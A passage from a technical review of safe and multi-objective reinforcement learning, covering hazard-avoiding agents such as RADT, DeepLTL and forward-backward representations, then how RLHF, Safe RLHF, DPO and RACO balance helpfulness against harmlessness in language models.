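AM-Lag is a weaker baseline than the retraining suggests, because its avoidance failed even on the widths it had trained for. RbSL did even worse, spending 36% to 70% of its steps inside the box. Cao and colleagues found the opposite order, probably because the training data differed. They report that the recovery policy learns poorly from random movement, and they filter such runs out of its training data. Li and Zitnik trained every method on random movement alone.

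RADT takes about ten hours to train on one processor, while the other methods take up to two. At two hours per training run, RADT saves time once the user has more than about five hazard settings that would each require retraining the other methods.

### Mazes with up to 20 hazards

In the mazes, a point moves along corridors to a goal, with circular hazards placed at random along the way. Li and Zitnik trained RADT with at most three hazards and again retrained AM-Lag for each number of hazards. The table shows results for a U-shaped maze.

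| Hazards | RADT: steps in hazards | RADT: reached the goal | AM-Lag: steps in hazards | AM-Lag: reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5% | 87% | 4.5% | 65% |
| 5 | 8.8% | 85% | 10.1% | 76% |
| 7 | 12.7% | 83% | 12.7% | 78% |
| 10 | 16.3% | 92% | 16.2% | 82% |
| 15 | 23.7% | 92% | 21.6% | 75% |
| 20 | 29.3% | 91% | 24.4% | 79% |

RADT avoided hazards about as well as AM-Lag with up to ten hazards, more than three times as many as it had trained with, but did worse than AM-Lag beyond that. In two larger mazes with dead ends and up to seven hazards, RADT reached the goal more often than AM-Lag and spent about the same time or less in hazards.

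RADT's success rate was higher in mazes with ten or more hazards than in those with seven or fewer. Li and Zitnik also measured how much weight the network gave to each part of the prompt when it chose its last action. With 15 or 20 hazards, the weight on each hazard dropped, but the weight on the goal stayed high. They expected some of this drop because so many circles overlap. Still, the balance seems to have shifted towards the goal as the prompt got longer, although nobody had specified that change.

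### Heart cells

The cell simulation is a harder test of generality because chance affects the outcome of each action. A state is a pattern of 15 genes, each on or off. An action flips one gene, and the simulation then makes ten random updates in which other genes respond. The goal is the gene pattern of the first heart field, a group of cells that develops into part of the heart.

Li and Zitnik ran 200 episodes with no hazard, found the state the cell passed through most often, named that state as the hazard and ran 200 more. They repeated this from several starting states, and the cell always reached the goal. From one start, the cell had passed through that state in every episode before they named it the hazard, and afterwards it took a longer path and never entered it. From another, the cell entered the hazard less often than before but could not always avoid it, because random updates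 sometimes led there.

In the remaining case, the cell started in the hazard and left after three steps instead of five. This response is useful, but the success label does not explain it. A run that starts inside a hazard always has the label 0, however soon it leaves, so the training data contained no example with the label 1 and a hazard at the starting point. RADT extrapolated sensibly to this unfamiliar prompt, but a designer has little reason to count on that elsewhere.

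Luck can make a risky route look safe, just as it can mislead an agent that imitates successful trips. If most of the recorded runs used a slippery ledge, those that stayed dry by luck would still have the label 1, and an agent imitating them would learn to take the ledge.

### Where the trade-off went

RADT doesn't require anyone to choose a penalty or a budget, but its success label is a simplified cost. A program sets the label by checking whether a run spends any steps inside the boxes, which is the same as counting those steps and checking whether the total is zero. RADT also predicts whether the current state is inside a hazard. This prediction relies on the same test that Li and Zitnik use as a cost function when they score the agents.

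The label is essential. The table shows the results at a box width of 0.16 with parts of the method removed.

| Version of RADT | Steps inside the box | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 4.9% | 98.9% |
| No success label | 62.9% | 92.1% |
| No success label, trained only on runs that avoided their boxes | 61.4% | 91.7% |
| No hazards in the prompt | 61.9% | 90% |
| Positions of hazards but not their sizes | 46.4% | 98% |
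| Boxes from the original recordings instead of redrawn ones | 37.2% | 98.3% |

Without the label, the arm spent as long in the box as it did when the prompt contained no hazards. Training only on successful runs did not help, which is surprising because a perfect imitator of those runs would avoid the boxes too. Li and Zitnik conclude that the network must be trained on failures to learn what is undesirable. The extra prediction may be part of the reason, since its answer is always "outside" if no run enters a box.

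In principle, the label removes the trade-off between reaching the goal and avoiding hazards. In a world without chance, a perfect imitator given the label 1 would copy only runs that reached the goal and stayed out of every box. But a real network has to generalise to combinations of goal and hazards that the recordings do not cover, and it can err towards the goal or towards safety. Several choices made during development affect which way it errs.

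The recordings used for training are one influence on the balance between avoiding hazards and completing the task. Adding cautious expert runs to the arm's training data improved RADT's avoidance of the largest box but lowered its success rate to 79%. The data also affected AM-Lag, even though that method has an explicit cost. When Li and Zitnik gave it the same share of expert data, 30%, its time in that box fell from 46% to 32% and its success rate fell from 96% to 83%.

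Choosing which version of the network to keep also involves a preference. Li and Zitnik saved and tested a version every 100 training steps. Among those with a success rate within five percentage points of the best, they kept the one that spent the least time in hazards. This is a ranking with slack: the goal comes first, but the agent may give up to five points of success to avoid hazards better. They applied the rule to every method, to exclude agents that stay safe by not moving. The rule requires test runs, so a designer who can't let the agent practise near real hazards needs a good simulator. They chose the weight α similarly, by trying values from 0.1 to 10 and comparing both scores.

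The shape used to describe a hazard in the prompt can also matter. The hazards in the mazes are circles, but RADT normally receives the square around each circle, and the square has 27% more area. When Li and Zitnik gave it the exact circles, its success rate rose by three to six percentage points and its time in hazards rose very slightly. The differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, but they are in the expected direction.

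The hazard's shape is the only one of these settings that the user controls. A user who wants the agent to keep farther away can draw a larger box. A user who would accept a little contact for a faster trip can only shrink the box or leave it out, and either way the agent's input no longer shows where the hazard really is.

### The case for leaving the balance open

Li and Zitnik don't fix a trade-off between reaching goals and avoiding hazards, because the best balance depends on the task and the user. Any formula that merges the two into one score sets that balance in advance. They also object that a strict limit treats avoidance as pass or fail, when the amount of contact often matters. A driver loses more time the longer the route stays in a construction zone, and cancer risk may grow the longer a cell stays in a dangerous state. They accept that a strict limit is right for some hazards.

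This is a good argument for reporting two scores, but it is less convincing as a description of the agent. A route planner can show a driver both routes and let the driver decide, but RADT has to take one. Which one it takes depends on the recordings, time limit and network version that people chose, and they may not have thought of those choices as decisions about safety. A multiplier or a budget at least makes the designer's preference visible to other people.

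The relabelling method could support a finer label. The program that checks a run against the boxes could count the run's steps inside them, and the user could then request a run with at most two such steps. Several recent methods already take a cost limit as an input. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which also trains a network to continue sequences, lets the user change the limit without retraining.

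It adds a penalty during training to bring the cost the agent incurs closer to the cost the user requests, since the two can differ.

*Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains one source of such gaps. Recorded runs that earn high rewards often have high costs too, so steering a planner towards reward also steers it towards hazards, even when the user has set a low limit on cost. When teaching the planner about reward, the method therefore treats runs that incur a cost in their opening steps as infeasible. In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent can't see the obstacles. It finds them by hitting them, remembers where they were on later attempts, and adjusts its caution to the limit it has received. All three methods give the user the control that RADT lacks, but they need both a reward and a cost.

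### Instructions with several goals and hazards

RADT accepts one goal and one set of hazards, which stay the same for the whole run. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) trains an agent to follow instructions in linear temporal logic, such as "avoid blue until you reach yellow, then go to green". The agent follows a new instruction in three steps, without further training.

1. A program translates the instruction into an automaton that tracks progress, including for instructions that never end, such as patrolling two zones for ever.
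2. The program lists the ways to satisfy the automaton. Each is a sequence of stages, with one set of conditions to reach and another to avoid at each stage.
3. The agent estimates the value of each sequence from its current state and follows the best one.

Because the estimate includes the hazards, the agent can consider them before it commits to a goal. For example, if it is told to reach green or yellow and never touch blue, it should head for yellow when blue zones surround the green one. The hazards must come from a fixed list of named features, such as colours, whereas RADT can take a box placed anywhere.

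DeepLTL still uses rewards. In training, the agent earns 1 for completing a random sequence and −1 for entering a set it should avoid, and either event ends the episode. Without a discount, these rewards make setting out and staying put equally good when the chance of success is 50%. The discount adds a preference for speed. At 0.99 per step, a safe route of 100 steps scores about 0.37. A route of 50 steps that enters a hazard halfway with probability *q* has an expected score of about 0.61 − 1.38*q*, which is higher if *q* is below 17%. Jackermeier and Abate want some preference for speed and accept a slightly lower chance of success for it, but the discount determines how much lower.

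In tests with a simulated robot among coloured zones, DeepLTL completed six complex instructions in 90% to 98% of episodes. The best earlier method, which handles one subtask at a time, completed them in 85% to 89% and needed more steps for every instruction.

*One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) argues that rewards of this kind do not make an agent safe when reaching a goal conflicts with avoiding a hazard. Entering a forbidden zone makes the instruction impossible to satisfy, so the paper's method, GenZ-LTL, treats avoidance as a hard constraint. The agent maximises its reward among the policies that stay safe or, if there are none, minimises the worst violation along its path. This gives it an objective when a hazard is unavoidable, but the worst violation does not depend on how long the contact lasts. A cell that starts in a dangerous state would get the same score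 whether it left after three steps or five.

GenZ-LTL also simplifies what the agent observes. Once the current stage is known, the agent needs to know only whether to reach or avoid a zone, not the zone's colour. For a robot that senses distances, the method merges the readings for all forbidden zones by keeping the shortest distance in each direction. The policy's input then stays the same size however many colours there are.

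*Jaxolotl* (Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate, 2026) compares six such methods under the same conditions, including DeepLTL, GenZ-LTL and the newer StructLTL (*Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, 2026). General methods that can plan several stages ahead had trouble as the number of named features grew. Methods that handled many features better were short-sighted and relied on simplifications designed for a particular environment. A short-sighted robot told to collect a parcel and then dock might go to the nearest parcel, even if another was right beside the dock.

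### Adding hazards to a finished policy

Some robotics researchers leave hazards out of training and deal with them when they appear. The method in *Zero-Shot Reactive Obstacle Avoidance for Generative Robot Policies* (2026) starts with a policy trained on demonstrations without obstacles. While the policy generates its next few movements, the method calculates a collision cost from the robot's distance to nearby objects and shifts the movements to reduce it. This still requires a cost function, but applies it to the plan instead of the training. The size of the shift affects how far the robot departs from what it learned.

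Small corrections to the robot's movements may not be enough when it has to make a large detour. *DetAug* (2026) prepares a policy for detours during training without using any information about the obstacles it will meet. In tests on real robots, methods that only corrected movements at run time failed on large detours, while DetAug matched or beat a policy trained with obstacles.

A user may also find it easier to describe a hazard than to draw a box around it. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) trains a safety filter, a separate component that can override a policy's actions, to take the hazard as a written instruction. In a block-stacking task, the filter still worked when the researchers changed two blocks to yellow and purple, colours it had not been trained on. However, the vision-language model that supplied its input had probably seen both colours.

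## State the preferences after training: reward-free pretraining and target distributions

A user who gives an agent a goal and some hazards before each run still can't specify how bad a wet wheel is compared with a late arrival. Some pretrained agents, called *behavioural foundation models*, accept a whole reward function before each run. During training they learn the visitation frequencies of many policies, so they can calculate expected returns when given a reward function.

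### A vector for every reward

*Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) introduced *forward-backward (FB) representations*, the best-known method of this kind. It trains two networks that output vectors, or lists of numbers. The forward network F describes where an action leads, and the backward network B describes how a state can be reached. A third vector, *z*, identifies a policy. The method combines two vectors by taking their dot product, which means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

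1. Collect recordings of moves, without rewards.
2. Draw a random vector *z*. Its policy takes, in each state, the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z.
3. Adjust both networks until F(s, a, z) · B(s′) equals the discounted number of visits that this policy will make to s′, divided by the share of the recordings spent in s′. Single moves are enough for this, because expected visits from one state are the visit happening now plus the discounted visits expected from the next state.
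4. When a reward arrives, average r(s) · B(s) over the recordings. The result is the *z* to use.

With that *z*, the score F · z adds up visits times rewards, so it is the policy's own expected return. A policy is optimal if it always takes the action with the highest expected return, given that it follows the same policy afterwards. Touati and Ollivier prove that perfectly trained networks give an optimal policy for every reward, without further learning or planning.

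### The weight comes back

For a task with a goal and some forbidden states, Touati and Ollivier set

z = B(goal) − λ · Σ B(forbidden state).

The goal bonus and the hazard penalty are thus added, with λ weighting the penalty. Suppose B(dock) is (1, 0), B(puddle) is (0, 1), and both are equally common in the recordings. Then *z* is (1, −λ). If the robot commits at the door to one of the four slippery routes, and discounting is negligible, F for each route is its pair of chances from the earlier table, up to a common scale.

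| Route | F | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 2 | Score at λ = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | (0.95, 0.40) | **0.55** | 0.15 | −9.05 |
| Middle | (0.60, 0.20) | 0.40 | 0.20 | −4.40 |
| Detour | (0.40, 0.02) | 0.38 | **0.36** | −0.10 |
| Stay | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | **0** |

These scores are ordinary weighted sums, so the robot changes routes at the same weights as before, and still no λ selects the middle route. The user can now try ten weights in a minute instead of training ten agents, but someone has to choose which weight to use.

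Because of the division in step 3, λ equals the penalty only if the goal and the hazard are equally common in the recordings. If the robot spent five times as many recorded steps in the puddle as at the dock, λ = 1 acts as a penalty of 0.2, and the robot takes the direct route until λ exceeds 7.2 rather than 1.45. Touati and Ollivier mention that λ has to account for these unknown frequencies. Averaging the reward over the recordings, as in step 4, avoids the problem.

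When the reward is a user's live reaction, the agent must explore to collect rewards before it can average them. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* proposes exploring with the pretrained policies themselves, balancing new policies against those that have already earned approval.

### Accuracy and coverage

In *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023) tested FB on 13 simulated tasks such as walking, jumping and reaching points in a maze. FB averaged 81% of the score of a standard algorithm trained separately for each task on the same recordings, and 85% with the best of three sets of recordings. In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) report that their newer variant outperforms FB by an average of 24% across ten domains. It learns the visits of only the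 policy that made the recordings, then improves on that policy once. This removes a circularity in FB, where the policies depend on F and F depends on the policies. According to *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026), researchers have also scaled these models up to control humanoid robots.

Zheng and colleagues also show that the "all" in the original title holds exactly only if the vectors have at least as many entries as there are state-action pairs. A room with 20 tiles and four actions needs 80, and a continuous world needs infinitely many. With shorter vectors, the predicted return is wrong by an arbitrarily large amount for some rewards. In Touati and Ollivier's description of the same loss, the method treats any part of a reward that is uncorrelated with B as zero. They also find that short vectors preserve long-range behaviour but blur rewards locally. This is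 a problem for hazards, which are often small and close to the best route. If B doesn't distinguish the puddle from the dry tile beside it, no λ will keep the robot on the dry tile.

The method also depends on the quality of the recordings. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that earlier FB methods did worse on small sets of recordings with little variety, and describes a more conservative version that addresses this. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that training on fixed recordings can cause errors when the networks evaluate actions that the recordings lack. *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (2025) instead collects better data by training several copies of F and using their disagreement to decide where to explore. A designer who wants to penalise a hazard later therefore needs recordings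 of the agent in or near it, which may be unsafe to make.

### Objectives beyond a sum of rewards

A *general utility* is any differentiable function of the agent's visitation frequencies, whereas a reward can only express a weighted sum of them. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) lets the user supply such a function after training.

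Ordinary FB can't do this because its policies are in practice deterministic. In a world with one state and two actions, where the aim is to use both actions equally, every deterministic policy gets the worst possible score. Soft FB therefore trains with a bonus for randomness. The length of *z* controls the strength of this bonus, giving a uniformly random policy at length 0 and an almost deterministic one close to length 1.

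Bagatella and colleagues prove that, with perfect training, some *z* comes arbitrarily close to the best Markov policy for any general utility. The main step is to show that every policy that gives each action some chance is the best policy for some reward plus the randomness bonus. That reward is the logarithm of the policy's probabilities. For the mixture that goes direct 47% of the time, which no ordinary reward can single out, the reward is log 0.47 for the direct route and log 0.53 for the detour. Always taking the detour then scores −0.63, while the 47% mixture scores 0, the maximum.

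Several preferences that defeated a single reward now fit.

| Preference | Function of the frequencies | Covered by the theorem? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal time in three rooms | Minus the squared differences from one third | Yes |
| Clean in one room and recharge in the other | p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁), where p₁ and p₂ are the chances of cleaning in each room | Yes |
| Best worst aim | The lower of two expected totals | Yes in effect: it has a kink, but the proof uses only continuity |
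| Puddle budget of 20% | Chance of docking, with a steep smooth penalty above 20% | Approximately |
| Strict ranking, or number of thresholds met | Jumps at some points | No |

The theorem doesn't show how to find *z*. Bagatella and colleagues draw 1,024 vectors at random, predict the visitation frequencies for each, score these predictions with the user's function and keep the vector with the best score. Di Ventura and colleagues consider this kind of search a borderline case of zero-shot learning, since the computation it needs grows with the number of policies it compares.

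The first tests used a toy world in which the agent jumps to a point and stays there. Scores range from about 0 to 1 and are averaged over three training runs. Both methods used a separate generative model to predict the frequencies.

| Objective | FB | Soft FB |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Imitate a random expert | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Spread out as widely as possible | 0.37 | 0.90 |
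| Maximise the lower of time at the goal and time elsewhere | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Be at the goal as much as possible, but less than 90% of the time | 0.00 | 0.65 |

The last row is the closest to a budget. A deterministic agent reaches the goal either always or never, so it either breaks the limit or earns nothing. Soft FB can do better, but its score of 0.65 is very rough, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.52. Without the separate generative model, it also scored 0.00 there. The accuracy of the predicted frequencies limits how well the search can work.

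On simulated walking robots and a maze, Soft FB was far better than FB at acting randomly on purpose and at imitating experts' actions. On ordinary rewards it matched FB or did slightly better. But it showed no clear gain on the two objectives that set one aim against another, a worst-aim rule for speed in two directions and a constraint on velocity. Deterministic policies may be good enough for those tasks. None of the constraints concerned a hazard, so it is still unknown whether the method helps with reach-avoid tasks at this scale.

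### Preferred outcomes as a distribution

Imitation suggests another way to specify behaviour, which is to write down the frequencies one would like to see. *Active inference*, a framework from neuroscience, does this with a *preference distribution* over states or observations. The agent predicts the outcomes of each plan, *p*, and compares them with the preferred outcomes, *q*, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

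D(p‖q) = Σ p(o) · log( p(o) / q(o) ), summed over outcomes.

It is zero when the two match. Active inference adds terms that favour plans from which the agent expects to learn something.

*Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) compares four ways of writing *q*. A *hard* preference puts nearly all the probability on one state, and a *soft* one spreads it across states, here according to their distance from the goal. Either kind can stay fixed or change at every time step to mark out a path. Ten agents of each type learned to cross an empty 3 × 3 grid from corner to corner in four moves. Six of the 256 possible move sequences succeed.

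When preferences changed over time, all ten agents with hard preferences succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards, while a few with soft preferences still failed occasionally. Agents with fixed preferences did worse. After a sharp drop around episode 50, at least 60% of them succeeded in most episodes, and those with soft preferences did very slightly better than those with hard ones. However, the agents with fixed preferences found all six paths, which Torresan and colleagues suggest might help them if a path were blocked.

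The failures occurred because the agents tried unfamiliar plans, which scored better than plans known to miss the goal. Suppose *q* gives the goal 92% and each of the other eight tiles 1%. A plan known to end on a wrong tile has a divergence of 4.6. If the agent can't predict where a plan will end, so that every tile is equally likely, the divergence is only 1.9, and lower is better. The grid had no hazards, so trying such plans wasted only a few episodes. Near a hazard, it could do more harm.

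Torresan and colleagues conclude that writing a preference distribution is effectively designing a reward. As *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020) also points out, minimising the divergence means maximising the expected value of log *q* plus a bonus for varied outcomes. The first term is an ordinary reward, which supports their conclusion.

### How much a small probability deters

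A designer might give a hazard a target probability close to zero and expect the agent to treat the hazard as a very large penalty. If the target is exactly zero, the penalty is infinite. The agent then rejects any plan that could lead to the hazard, as it would under a strict ranking with safety first. If every plan could lead to the hazard, the agent can't rank them. Wu, Kang and Yin (2026), in *IncentRL*, give the example of an unwanted outcome with a 70% chance. The divergence is infinite with a target of 0 and 4.22 with a target of 0.001. They warn that replacing the zero changes the objective.

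As long as an outcome's target probability is above zero, the penalty for that outcome grows only logarithmically as the target shrinks. Suppose the robot's target is 90% for the dock, 9.9% for staying dry somewhere else and 0.1% for the puddle. Staying at the door has a divergence of 2.31. A crossing that ends either at the dock or in the puddle has a lower divergence if the chance of the puddle is below about 42%, so the robot accepts a risk far above the 0.1% target. Without the bonus for varied outcomes, the limit would be 32%. To bring the accepted risk down to 1%, the designer would have to set the puddle's target probability to about 10⁻⁹⁸. A target probability acts as a penalty rather than a permitted accident rate, and the designer should work out its indifference point like that of any other reward.

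### A preference weight of 0.72

Wu and colleagues keep the task's reward *r* and subtract a preference penalty from it:

r − β · D(p‖q).

Their exact example has a single choice between two actions and two possible outcomes, with targets of 75% and 25%. The first action earns no reward but produces the outcomes in exactly those proportions, so its score is 0. The second earns a reward of 1 but always produces the second outcome. Its divergence from the targets is log 4, or about 1.39, so its score is 1 − 1.39β. The agent switches from the second action to the first as β rises past 1/log 4, or about 0.72. At 0.70 it collects the whole reward regardless of the preferences, and at 0.75 it matches the preferences exactly and earns no reward. This threshold is specific to the example. If the reward were 10 instead of 1, the switch would come at 7.2.

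They also prove that the penalty can lower the task's return by at most β · C / (1 − γ), where C is the largest possible divergence. This bound is useful only when the penalty weight β is tiny. With β = 0.01, a smallest target probability of 0.001 and a discount of 0.99, the bound is 6.9, which is too large to limit the loss on a task whose total reward is 1.

In Wu and colleagues' experiment, an agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Averaged over three training runs, it succeeded in 98% of attempts with β = 0.01, compared with 90.5% without the penalty. They acknowledge that this is weak evidence for the KL formula. They calculated the "outcomes" from the agent's distance to the goal, so the penalty is a nonlinear distance penalty plus at least 2.76β for every step. A plain distance or step penalty might have worked as well, and they plan to test that. Distance can also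 mislead the agent when the key lies in the opposite direction from the goal.

### Planning with a learned model

An agent can also learn a *world model*, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and use preferences only when it plans. Training the model requires no reward, but Touati and colleagues point out that each new reward then requires heavy planning. Di Ventura and colleagues exclude planning from zero-shot learning because it constructs behaviour that the trained agent did not already contain.

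For the robot, a planner could imagine many sequences of moves and choose the one with the lowest

moves still needed to reach the dock + w · wet moves.

The weight *w* is the familiar hazard penalty, and its effect depends on the length of the plan. With a six-move plan, the direct route has a penalty of 2*w*, and the eight-move detour has a penalty of 2 because it is still two moves short of the goal. The robot avoids the water only if *w* is above 1. With an eight-move plan, the detour has no penalty, so any positive weight is enough. A designer who shortens the plan to save computing time may send the robot through the water without changing the weight.

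## Language models: training on helpfulness and harmlessness together

Developers of language models want answers that help the user and do no harm, but these aims conflict for some requests. In the terms used for the robot, the user's prompt is the state, the answer is the action, and the model is a policy that gives each possible answer a probability. Developers usually train the model on people's comparisons of answers, so the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness depends on what those people judge and how often.

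### One reward model for two kinds of judgement

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the older method from the first section, developers adjust the reward model's scores until they predict people's choices. The usual formula, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, is

P(people prefer answer a to answer b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of 2 predicts that 88% of people choose the higher-scoring answer.

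Suppose a user asks how to open a locked filing cabinet. The model can give full lock-picking instructions, suggest a locksmith, or refuse. People who judge helpfulness rank the answers in that order. People who judge harmlessness rank the instructions last and choose between the other two at random. The data show which answer won each comparison but not which standard the person applied. The table shows each answer's average win rate against the other two.

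| Share of comparisons judged for helpfulness | Full instructions | Locksmith | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| 55% | 55% | 61% | 34% |
| 70% | 70% | 57.5% | 22.5% |

If every pair appears equally often, the reward model ranks the answers by these averages, which voting theorists call *Borda counts*. Fitting the formula makes each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. The predicted number rises with the score, so answers with more wins get higher scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024) proved this result in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use *hidden context* to mean anything that influences people's choices but is missing from the data, such as the standard each person applied.

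In the second row, the instructions beat the locksmith in 55% of direct comparisons but get a lower score, because the locksmith does better against refusals. If the developer removed all refusals from the data, the instructions would come first. They also come first once more than 60% of the comparisons concern helpfulness, so a developer can change how the model handles lock-picking just by collecting more of those comparisons.

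Comparisons also don't record how strong a preference is. Suppose the instructions are 1 point better than the locksmith on helpfulness and 10 points worse on harmlessness. With 70% of the weight on helpfulness, the average difference is 0.7 − 3 = −2.3, which favours the locksmith. The reward model still ranks the instructions first, because they win 70% of the comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a range of scores for each answer, so that developers can use a wide range as a sign of hidden disagreement.

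### A separate cost for harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai and colleagues, 2023) applied the budget approach to language models. People judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. People also marked individual answers as safe or unsafe, and the cost model was trained to score unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below. Dai and colleagues then trained the language model to maximise its average reward while keeping its average cost within a limit, using a multiplier that was adjusted during training, as in the robot's case. They applied this method to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds.

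The separate judgements remove one source of hidden context, but the limit applies to the average cost. Suppose the locksmith answer has a reward of 2 and a cost of −1, and the instructions have a reward of 3 and a cost of 2. If the limit is zero, the best policy gives the instructions a third of the time, because two safe answers offset one unsafe answer. Safe answers to ordinary questions can also offset unsafe answers to other questions. A limit below zero allows fewer unsafe answers, but the developer has to choose how far below zero to set it.

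### How direct preference optimisation does without a reward model

After training a reward model, RLHF usually looks for the policy π that maximises

expected r(x, y) − β · D(π‖π_ref),

where *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer and π_ref the reference model from which training started. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous section, and β controls how strongly it holds the new model close to the reference. The best policy is

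π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β · log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one score from another. What remains depends only on the two models' probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues used this in 2023 to create direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

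−log σ(β · log[π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺)] − β · log[π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻)]),

averaged over the comparisons, where y⁺ is the answer that people chose and y⁻ the one they rejected. The reward inside DPO, mentioned in the first section, is β times this log ratio.

DPO therefore has the same problem with mixed comparisons, and β can amplify it. Suppose people compare only the instructions and the refusal, and 60% choose the instructions. The best fit gives the instructions an implied reward log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher than the refusal's. With β = 0.1, this multiplies the ratio of the instructions' probability to the refusal's by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If the reference model gave both answers equally often, the trained model would give the instructions 98% of the time. RLHF with a perfectly trained reward model would produce the same policy.

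### Comparison sets that pull in opposite directions

A developer with separate sets of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness can calculate a DPO loss for each. The gradient of each loss indicates how to change the model's parameters to reduce that loss. The simplest method adds the gradients with fixed weights, but the resulting step can make the model better at one aim and worse at the other.

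*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called RACO that corrects the step. "Reward-free" means only that the method has no separate reward model. At each step, the algorithm does the following.

1. Compute the weighted sum of the gradients, using the weights that the user supplied.
2. Find the correction, up to a fraction *c* of that sum's length, that most improves the progress of the aim that is doing worst. The correction is itself a mixture of the gradients.
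3. Reduce any coefficient in that mixture that exceeds the user's weight for the aim.
4. Rescale the mixture to the permitted length and add it to the weighted sum.

The first two steps come from an earlier method, CAGrad. Chen and colleagues added the third, clipping, because they found that CAGrad often moved too far towards the aim with the smaller weight.

A two-parameter model is enough to show the effect. Suppose the direction (1, 0) improves helpfulness fastest and (−1, 1) improves harmlessness fastest. The user weights helpfulness at 0.8 and harmlessness at 0.2, and *c* is 0.8. Progress on an aim is the dot product of its direction with the step.

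| Method | Step | Progress on helpfulness | Progress on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | (0.60, 0.20) | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| CAGrad | (0.31, 0.61) | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| RACO | (0.66, 0.70) | 0.66 | 0.05 |

The weighted sum makes the model more harmful. CAGrad treats the two aims equally, although the user cares four times as much about helpfulness. RACO mostly improves helpfulness, without making the model more harmful.

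Chen and colleagues prove that, with small enough steps, the gradient of the weighted loss is zero at any point where RACO settles. Every such point is also *Pareto-critical*, meaning that no small change would improve every aim at once. Ordinary training on the weighted loss is also meant to reach such points, so the proof doesn't guarantee that RACO finds a better compromise, and the user still has to choose the weights. Any advantage must come from the route training takes and from which of several possible end points it reaches. Chen and colleagues also prove that, for two aims, clipping improves the guaranteed reduction in the weighted loss at each step.

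Their experiments suggest that the training method matters. One task was to write summaries that were both good and short, but in 60% of its 92,858 comparisons the better summary was the longer one. When one aim was given more weight, the two weighted-loss methods generally improved it at the other's expense, while RACO improved both.

For helpfulness and harmlessness, Chen and colleagues trained four small models on comparisons from the Safe RLHF project. GPT-5.1, another language model, compared RACO's answers with those of the same two rivals. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO won between 53% and 77% of the time in all eight match-ups. With equal weights it narrowly lost three of them, and with 0.8 on harmlessness its win rate fell as low as 43%. The researchers explain that GPT-5.1 had instructions to put harmlessness first, while RACO gave up a little harmlessness for much more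 helpfulness. A judge with different instructions might have reversed some of these results.

The correction size *c* also has to be chosen, and Chen and colleagues tuned it for each kind of model, from 0.4 to 0.8. A larger value produced longer summaries of slightly better quality, so *c* also affected the trade-off that the weights were supposed to control.

### Letting people decline to choose

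All these methods require a winner in every comparison, but a person may be unable to choose between a more helpful answer and a safer one. This violates the completeness axiom that a single reward relies on. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) note that developers commonly discard such cases. They add the label *incomparable* to the usual labels of first better, second better and equal.

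Their model learns one utility for each aim. With two aims, let δ₁ and δ₂ be the first answer's lead on each. The four labels get these scores:

- first better: (δ₁ + δ₂) / 2
- second better: −(δ₁ + δ₂) / 2
- equal: α
- incomparable: γ · |δ₁ − δ₂| / √2 + β.

The probability of each label is proportional to the exponential of its score, and α, β and γ describe how readily a person uses the last two labels. This β is unrelated to the β in DPO. With α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 1, an answer that leads by 4 on both aims wins with probability 94%. If it leads by 4 on helpfulness but trails by 4 on harmlessness, the probability of "incomparable" is 98%.

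The extra label makes learning harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more aims, no model that behaves sensibly in the extreme cases can have a convex loss, one where moving downhill always leads to the best fit. Roughly, if one answer is both much more helpful and much more harmful than another, the two are incomparable, whichever comes first. Halfway between the original pair and the swapped pair lies a pair of equal answers. A convex loss that made "incomparable" almost certain at both ends would also make it almost certain in the middle, where the right label is "equal". Their bound on the learning error therefore includes a term that does not vanish. Even after the model has learned the separate rewards, someone has to choose among the Pareto-optimal policies.

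### When opposed rewards cancel

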